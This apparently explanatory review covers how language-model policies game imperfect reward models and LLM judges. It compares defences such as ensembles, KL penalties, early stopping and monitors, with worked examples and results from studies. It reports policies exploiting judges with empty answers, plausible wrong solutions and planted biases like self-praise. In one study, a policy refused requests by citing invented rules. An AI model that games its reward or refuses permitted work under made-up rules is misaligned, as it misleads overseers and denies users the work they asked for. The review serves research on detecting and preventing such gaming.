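# Defences against gaming when language models are optimised toward imperfect judges: ensembles, randomised prompts, KL penalties and hardened judges compared

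## How judges are used to train and select answers

A judge is a model whose scores developers use to train another model, called the policy, or to choose among its answers. The policy can answer a prompt in many ways, each with some probability, and training raises the probability of answers that the judge scores highly. For selection, developers have the policy write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Every judge overrates some answers, however, and both methods favour these along with the good ones. Scores can then keep rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. Researchers have developed defences for most stages of the process, from the wording of the judge's prompt to limits on how much training can change the policy.

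### Why a model does the scoring

Some tasks can be scored without a judge. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used rules to score answers when training a reasoning model on maths, code and logic. The policy put its final result in a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. The developers kept learned judges out of this part of the training because they had seen policies game such judges.

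Most tasks have no answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples summarising long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. People can mark answers to such tasks, but not as fast as training requires. R1-Zero, the precursor of DeepSeek's R1, was trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, more than five million answers in all. A model can mark that many, and when that model is a language model, the practice is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

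Judges are also used when an answer key exists. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". A language model can recognise the two as equal. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using several kinds of checker for a single model: rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, a model that checks answers in science and engineering, and further judges for conversation, web search and long research reports.

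### Reward models and prompted judges

A reward model is a judge that developers train on preference data to output one number per answer. People, or a model standing in for them, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeStealer*, give the usual training loss for a prompt q with a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻:

loss = −log σ( R(q, a⁺) − R(q, a⁻) )

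Here R is the reward model's output and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If both answers get the same score, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, σ gives 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so a reward model has no natural zero, and adding 5 to every score would not change the loss. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call such scores translation-invariant.

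A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to evaluate answers. Its prompt contains the question, one or more candidate answers, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It outputs a score or a preference, often with reasons. Developers can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria come from its training data. But Sun and colleagues note that a prompted judge's verdicts may change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and the randomness of sampling.

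Some judges combine the two. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, the judge that scores conversational answers is a reasoning model that works from a prompt but was also trained on preference pairs, with a loss much like the one above.

### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric scores

Either kind of judge can score pointwise (a number for one answer), pairwise (the better of two) or listwise (a whole set in order). Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer, so pairwise verdicts must be converted into numbers. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a judge to compare each answer with a fixed reference answer, and the answer's estimated chance of winning becomes its reward.

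A rubric breaks the judgement into explicit criteria for the prompt. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions of quality separately, from atomic ones, which use only yes-or-no questions. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), yes-or-no questions are practical because the judge does not have to compare answers directly or keep a numerical scale consistent from one answer to the next.

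The verdicts still have to become a single reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, take the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Gunjal and colleagues give an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If a rubric has one of each and an answer misses only the important one, its reward is (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. In a second version, they show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10. They then don't have to choose numerical weights, but they can't see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other. An answer key fits the same formula as a rubric with a single criterion, that the answer matches the known result.

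### A policy with three kinds of answer

In a simple example, a policy can respond to a prompt with a good answer, a weak answer, or an exploit, which is a kind of answer that the judge overrates and that optimisation can reinforce. An exploit might contain little besides confident claims that it is thorough.

| Answer | Probability before optimisation | True value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
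| Good | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weak | 49% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exploit | 1% | 0 | 1.0 |

The judge's score is the proxy score, the number that training or selection uses. The true value serves as the gold score, the best available measure of real quality. In practice, a gold score comes from an answer key, people or a stronger judge, and researchers keep it out of training so they can check the result against it.

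Before any optimisation, the average true value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.49 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.496, and the average proxy score is 0.506. The judge scores 99 answers in 100 exactly right, and the two averages differ by only 0.01. Still, a policy that always gave the good answer would raise the average true value to only 0.6. The average would fall to 0 if the policy always gave the exploit, even though the judge would give every answer a perfect 1.0.

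### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores to update the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method. One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*.
2. The judge scores every answer in the group.
3. Each score becomes an advantage: the score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
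4. An update to the policy makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, more strongly the larger the advantage. A clipping rule restrains how much a single update can shift.
5. The updated policy writes answers to new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

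The standardisation in step 3 has a large effect on what happens after an exploit first appears. If a group of 16 has eight good and eight weak answers, with a mean proxy score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, good answers get an advantage of +1 and weak ones −1, and the policy moves towards good answers. If an exploit replaces one of the weak answers, the mean rises to 0.54 and the standard deviation to 0.15. The exploit then gets an advantage of +3.0, while each good answer gets +0.4 and each weak one −0.9. The exploit's advantage is almost as large as that of the eight good answers combined. If each answer has a 1% chance of being an exploit, roughly one group in seven will contain at least one.

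Adding the same amount to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the scoring is correct, and that some variants of GRPO filter them out or drop the division by the standard deviation.

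### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N does not change the policy's weights, so it needs no training run. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the method as a lightweight alternative or complement to reinforcement learning. However, each delivered answer requires generating and scoring N answers.

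When the highest-scoring answer is selected, only the order of the scores matters. An exploit that scores 0.61 would beat a good answer with a slightly lower score just as surely as an exploit that scores 1.0 would, whereas under GRPO the 0.61 exploit would get hardly more reinforcement than the good answer. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the danger to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The more answers the judge compares, the more likely it is to have overestimated the top-scoring one.

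### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Training and selection both pull the answers away from what the policy would originally have given. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the policy π and the reference model π_ref, which is the policy as it was before this training:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The fraction divides the new policy's probability of giving an answer by the reference model's, and the formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy identical to the reference model has a KL divergence of 0. In the example, a policy that always gave the good answer would have doubled that answer's probability, so its divergence would be log 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always gave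 the exploit would have multiplied the exploit's probability by 100, so its divergence would be log 100, or 4.61 nats.

Many training methods subtract a KL penalty, which is this distance times a coefficient β, from their objective, so a larger move is worthwhile only if the proxy score rises by more than the penalty does. Best-of-N also creates a distance, because the selected answers follow a different distribution from the model's answers before selection. Gao and colleagues compute it as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16. The formula assumes that no two answers tie for the top score.

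### Gaming, noise and constant bias

Gaming means raising the proxy score without raising real quality, or while lowering it. Much of the literature calls it reward hacking or overoptimisation. It takes more than a judge that makes mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

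judge's score = gold score + bias + noise

The bias depends on features of the answer, such as its length or tone. In their definition, gaming occurs when training raises the average bias while the average gold score stays level or falls.

If a judge scores every answer 0.2 too high, optimisation can't exploit the error. GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean score, and best-of-N picks the same winner as before. A judge that is too harsh on one prompt and too lenient on another can't be exploited this way either, because both methods compare only answers to the same prompt.

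Noise, by contrast, can make the wrong answer win any single comparison. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define an error as random if, among equally correct answers, it does not depend on the prompt or the answer's content. The policy cannot learn to exploit such errors because no way of writing makes a favourable one more likely. Gupta and Joshi describe how much of the training signal remains when a judge only accepts or rejects answers. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (the false-positive rate) and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then receives an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one ρ⁺, so the right answer leads by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With rates of 20% and 10%, the lead shrinks from 1 to 0.7. This slows learning, but training still favours right answers as long as the lead is above zero.

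Gao and colleagues derive a similar result for graded scores. If gold scores are normally distributed and the judge adds independent, normally distributed noise, an answer's expected gold score rises linearly with its proxy score. The slope is the variance of the gold scores divided by the sum of the gold-score and noise variances. If the two variances are equal, an answer that leads another in proxy score leads by half as much in gold score, on average. Optimising against such a judge therefore improves gold scores by less than proxy scores, but on average it never makes the answers worse.

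These results do not cover exploits, because the judge's mistake then depends on the answer, and the policy can produce more of whatever triggers it. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable only if the policy can produce the trigger often enough at the start for training to reinforce it, so a flaw that is harmless with one policy may be serious with another. In the example, the judge's bias is 1.0 for the exploit and zero for every other answer, and the exploit's 1% probability is high enough for training to reinforce it.

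### Where a defence can act

Developers may leave the exploit's score at 1.0 and limit how far the policy moves towards it, either with a KL penalty or by choosing more cautiously among the N answers. They can also combine the scores of several judges, which helps if at least one judge marks the exploit down and the combining rule gives that judge enough weight. They can vary the judge's prompt or rubric so that the same trick does not earn 1.0 every time. Finally, they can build the judge differently, for instance by training it on known exploits or by giving it a critic's objections before it decides.

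## How gaming starts and how it is measured

Optimising against an imperfect judge often improves answers before it makes them worse. Best-of-N does this even in the simple example with three kinds of answer, where 1% of the policy's answers are worthless exploits that the judge scores at 1.0.

| N | Chance that the judge picks an exploit | Average judge's score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
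| 1 | 1.0% | 0.506 | 0.496 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.614 | 0.565 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.659 | 0.511 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.790 | 0.315 |

With five answers to choose from, the judge mostly picks good answers over weak ones. With 16, a good answer is almost always available, so extra samples do little except raise the chance of drawing an exploit. With 19 or more, the selected answers are worse on average than unselected ones, even though the judge's score is still rising.

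### The scaling curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall for reward models in 2022. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one this "gold" model scored higher as the preferred answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

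They found a formula for the gold score under each method of optimisation, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy's gold score is set to zero. The constant α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), so halving β would double both the peak score and the d at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

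Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers drifting away from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Independent noise alone would not make the gold score fall.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more preference data also helped. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both while the gold score rose and while it fell, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

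*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. The curve can therefore appear even without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 experiments had left unclear. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases √(log M) by only 41%. According to their theory, the KL divergence that developers allow should grow with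 log M. Allowing less misses some of the possible improvement, and allowing more risks gaming. They tested this by selecting or reweighting sampled answers and did not train a policy.

In these experiments, the gold model also supplied the labels for the judges, so the experiments do not measure any difference between the gold model's preferences and what people want.

### The same curve with language-model judges

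Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar divergence with prompted judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields.

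Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected, which they call the exploitation rate. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

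Most of the judges' mistakes were mundane. They marked a criterion as met when the answer met only part of it (36% of cases), left the required content unstated (35%), or covered the right topic but not the specific point (29%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in almost the same proportions.

The gold score does not always rise before it falls. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on grade-school maths problems with judges that did not see the correct answers. One judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's test answers at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while accuracy, the gold score here, fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of 12 pairings of policy and judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained about 5 points,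 so the judges had held it back. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with this direct reward.

The exploits in these runs were wrong solutions that looked ordinary. A strong judge accepted one that was correct until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

### Which mistake the policy exploits first

Judges have many flaws, and training reinforces only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one a policy will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

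exposure = answers per training step × share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

Exposure is the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards a pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 3% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 4.6 times. A pattern that gets past the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers is rewarded about 0.7 times. The second pattern exploits a worse flaw in the judge, but the policy will usually find the first one sooner.

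The researchers tested this with 14 patterns, which are short answers without content that some judges accept as correct. The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the shares, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. They then measured how often each version produced each pattern and how often each judge accepted it, and recorded their predictions before training.

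In 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, a pattern took hold in 12. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

Lyu and colleagues also compared how well different measures separate exploited patterns from unexploited ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one, for which chance is 0.5. Exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937 and the judge's general accuracy 0.379. General accuracy scored below 0.5 because the more accurate judges were, if anything, exploited more. The comparison puts it at a disadvantage because it assigns the same risk to every pattern under a given judge.

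A fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers than the original judge it was tuned from (97.9% against 93.3%). However, it accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

Accuracy still matters for other kinds of exploit. Across the 12 pairings in Wang's maths experiments, policies tended to fool a judge less if it had initially been better at separating right answers from wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69). Accuracy probably mattered here because the policies exploited ordinary wrong solutions, which are common in accuracy tests. Empty answers are so rare at the start that a judge can misjudge nearly all of them and still score well.

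### Why hard prompts are more exposed

In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, patterns took hold only on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This is largely because GRPO standardises rewards within each group of answers. If a judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if it accepts five, each gets only about 0.7. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard prompts and almost two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard prompt as on an easy one.

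A pattern must also do better than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers at the start, the expected reinforcement of a pattern is proportional to

share of answers that follow the pattern × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

When the judge already accepts 64% of answers, a pattern that it accepts 60% of the time becomes less common.

Fixing one flaw in the judge may only lead the policy to exploit another. In two repeat runs, the researchers made the judge reject the pattern that had taken hold before. A different pattern then took hold, only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. Once that exploit fills most of each group, another pattern can displace it if the judge accepts the new pattern even more often and the policy still produces it.

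No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the 36 runs. With 256 answers per step, the exploit in the simple example would have an exposure of 2.56. Natural rates can be much lower. The policies without planted patterns did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. But Lyu and colleagues tested only one small policy and a known list of patterns, and larger policies may find exploits that are not on that list.

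### Scoring checkpoints with a stronger judge

When there is no answer key, developers can have a stronger judge, kept out of training, score the policy at regular intervals. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this every 20 steps, using medical prompts from outside the training set. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger "gold" judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per token, too much to use throughout training. In the run without the paper's defence of randomly leaving out rubric criteria, the gold judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

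A large difference between the two scores at a single checkpoint is weak evidence of gaming, because one judge may be stricter. The change in the difference during training is more informative. *SeekJudge* (2026) applies this test to agents that operate a computer, using a rule-based check for the gold score. With one judge, the proxy pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points during training and the rule-based pass rate by only 5.1, so the difference grew by 25 points. With the SeekJudge reward model, it grew by 4.2 points.

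A constant bias in either judge cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's errors may change as the policy changes. Random errors in the gold judge can also look like mistakes that several training judges share.

A gold judge may also miss gaming altogether. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges on labels from GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the gold judge. When policies were trained against judges without a reasoning step, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual, with a later and higher peak for larger judges. When the judges had learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning, the gold score kept rising.

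Many of these high-scoring answers were useless. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one such policy. In all of them, it refused the request, cited an invented rule against it and added a note approving the refusal. Changing the gold judge's instructions did not solve the problem. A second judge that had no part in training can also overrate such answers. GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, gave this 8-billion-parameter policy a higher score than Gemini 2.5 on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

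A gold judge that uses the same rubric as the training judge can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the original policy with the one trained on medical questions under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded answers for including something. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise.

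### Comparing verdicts with known answers

Researchers can measure a judge's errors directly on tasks that have an answer key, as long as they keep the key out of the reward. Kenton and colleagues did this with maths problems. At each stage of training, they calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship, and they treat a fall in it as reward hacking. Accuracy can hide such a fall. If 73% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 73% of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are right. In training with an ordinary judge, the coefficient fell steadily while the reward rose.

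Developers can use the method to learn how a judge behaves on maths, where they could have used the answer key as the reward instead. Kenton and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to tasks with no clear right answer, where a judge may be worse at distinguishing persuasive answers from sound ones.

Even with an answer key, measuring accuracy only on sampled answers can overstate progress. In one of Wang's pairings, accuracy on randomly sampled answers to test problems rose by 13 percentage points in 50 steps, but accuracy hardly changed when the policy chose the most probable continuation at every point. The policy had become more consistent, but there was no sign that it could solve more problems.

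### Planting a known bias

Researchers can also build a flaw into the judge so that they know what to look for. Wang and colleagues added 0.5 to a language-model judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases or self-praise. The score without the bonus served as the gold score. They tested each of the four features on instruction-following and medical tasks, giving eight settings.

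The researchers dated the start of gaming to the first step at which two measures had both passed their thresholds: the difference between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result. Gaming began in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. They suspect that the feature was too rare in the other two for the policy to discover it in time.

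When gaming started depended on how the feature related to success at the task. The researchers compared the odds of the feature appearing in successful and unsuccessful answers over the first 60 steps. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers (odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57), and gaming started late, at steps 478 and 460. Blessing phrases in medical answers were about equally common in both (1.02), and gaming started at step 68. One explanation is that training makes whatever accompanies successful answers more common, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. With only six cases, the evidence for this is suggestive at best.

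The planted biases were also used to test monitors that see only the training logs. An agent that compared early and late answers and then narrowed down when the gaming started was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, detected nothing in three of the six runs. All six runs contained gaming, so the comparison does not measure false alarms.

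Real judges have several biases at once, and nobody has a list of them. A monitor that finds a single planted bias may miss a subtler combination. The gold score in this setup also comes from a language model, and the policy can exploit that model's biases too.

### Human checks

People can notice exploits that no one has thought to measure, as the invented rules in the experiments by Liu and colleagues show. They can also correct the other measurements. Wang checked 300 answers that a judge had accepted but the automatic comparison with the answer key had marked wrong. In 5.7% of them, the comparison had misread the answer, so the judge had not made a mistake.

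Such checks cover a tiny fraction of the answers in a training run, and they come late if people start reading only after the scores look suspicious. Human verdicts are also imperfect as a gold score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but considerable disagreement remained in both comparisons. Gao and colleagues point out that human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. If a policy learns to produce such answers, asking more labellers of the same kind will not reveal it.

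### Early stopping

The most direct use of these measurements is early stopping, in which developers end training when the gold score peaks or go back to the checkpoint at the peak. In the science experiments by Yang and colleagues, the gold score without any defence fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600, so stopping near step 200 would have avoided a loss of more than 21 percentage points. Developers can't use the training judge's score to decide when to stop, because in all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues it was highest at or close to the final checkpoint, even where the panel's score had peaked long before.

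Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As training teaches the policy to satisfy the rubric unprompted, the two probabilities move closer together. The gap between them tracked the panel's score in every run, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. But the signal depends on the rubric, so it can't be used to detect when the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

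Kenton and colleagues note that developers cannot tell which checkpoint is best without a trustworthy gold score. A noisy gold score also tends to overstate the quality of the checkpoint chosen with it, for the same reason that best-of-N favours answers the judge has scored too highly.

Early stopping limits the damage from a flawed judge but gives up improvements that a better judge would have allowed. In the simple example, the best choice is N = 5, with an average true value of 0.565. If the judge gave the exploit its true score of 0, the average would reach almost 0.6 at N = 16 and would not fall afterwards. In several of Wang's maths runs, accuracy never rose above its starting level, so the best checkpoint was the policy before training.

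## Penalising distance from the starting model

Early stopping works only if developers have a gold score for deciding when to stop. A KL penalty doesn't need one and applies from the first step of training.

Developers often train reward models on answers similar to the reference model's, so these judges are more reliable when the policy stays close to that model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a summarisation task. As the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grew, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers fell towards 50%, no better than guessing.

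### The objective and its optimum

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

objective = average judge's score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With s(y) for the judge's score of answer y, this is the same as

objective = Σ π(y) · [ s(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The policy that maximises it has an exact formula:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( s(y) / β ) / Z

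The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the score, which gives s(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

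objective = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if π equals π\*, so no other policy does better.

The formula also implies that answers with equal scores keep the same proportions as in the reference model, because their probabilities change by the same factor. Suppose a judge only accepts or rejects answers, and 80% of the answers it accepts at the start are right. At the optimum, 80% of the accepted answers are still right, whatever the value of β. The penalty therefore keeps this share from falling, but also from rising.

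In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made an exploit rarer. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Three kinds of answer under a KL penalty

In the simple example, the optimum for three values of β looks like this:

| β | Good | Weak | Exploit | Average judge's score | Average true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
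| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1.0% | 0.506 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 39% | 2.6% | 0.533 | 0.507 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 24% | 9.8% | 0.591 | 0.493 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 6% | 49% | 0.784 | 0.294 | 1.74 |

At β = 0.5, the policy is slightly better than before training. At 0.2, two-thirds of its answers are good, but the exploits already cancel out the gain. At 0.1, almost half the answers are worthless.

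The best β, about 0.36, gives an average true value of 0.508, whereas best-of-N reached 0.565 with five answers. The exploit scores 0.4 above the good answer, which scores only 0.2 above the weak one. Because the factor is exponential, any β low enough to favour good answers strongly over weak ones favours the exploit over good answers even more strongly. The size of the exploit's lead makes no difference to best-of-N.

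The penalty works much better against an exploit that the judge scores only slightly above the best alternative. If the exploit scored 0.61 instead of 1.0, its share at β = 0.1 would be 1.9%, and the average true value would be 0.566.

The penalty depends on how much an answer's probability changes, not on the answer's quality, so it also limits useful changes. If the judge gave the exploit its true score of 0, the optimum would have an average true value of 0.519 at β = 0.5, compared with 0.577 at β = 0.1. Setting β to 0.5 limits the exploit but gives up most of the improvement possible with a flawless judge.

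### Where the penalty enters training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of the whole answer's probability ratio is therefore a sum over tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual estimate of the penalty at token t:

β · [ log π(token t) − log π_ref(token t) ]

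Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If training has raised a token's probability from 20% to 40%, the penalty is β · log 2, or 0.069 for β = 0.1. If training has made a token less likely, the term is negative, but the average over the policy's own answers is never negative. Developers have to keep a copy of the reference model and run it on every answer to calculate these terms.

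One common arrangement includes the penalty in the reward. Each token receives its own penalty, and the last token also receives the judge's score. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists these reasons for the practice: it stabilises training, keeps the text fluent and limits gaming. GRPO usually puts the KL divergence in the loss instead, as a term separate from the advantages.

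The effect of a given β depends on whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss. If the scores in a GRPO group have a standard deviation of 0.1, standardising them makes their differences ten times as large but leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged, so the penalty has a tenth of the weight it would have against the raw scores. Judges also use different scales, so a β of 0.01 may be stronger or weaker in one experiment than in another. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

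### Why many recipes leave it out

When the reward comes from rules, there may be little gaming for a penalty to prevent. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the penalty for such tasks, which lets the policy move further from the starting model. Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

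Ackermann and colleagues found that a penalty can lower accuracy. They trained two small policies on grade-school maths with a rule-based reward for correctness and format. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the difference was only half a percentage point.

The argument for dropping the penalty when training against an answer key does not directly apply to a language-model judge, which is easier to game. Liu and colleagues still dropped it because it had not improved their results.

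### Experiments that varied the weight

In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained with several values of β and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence. The runs all followed the same curve, so a larger β did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. It made the policy settle at an earlier point on the curve, which is why the researchers compared the penalty to early stopping.

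The judge's score at a given KL divergence did rise, so the penalty widened the difference between the two scores. The researchers left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning runs, and warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also noticed that PPO, their training method, indirectly slows the policy's movement by limiting each update, and that this seemed to cause less gaming than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

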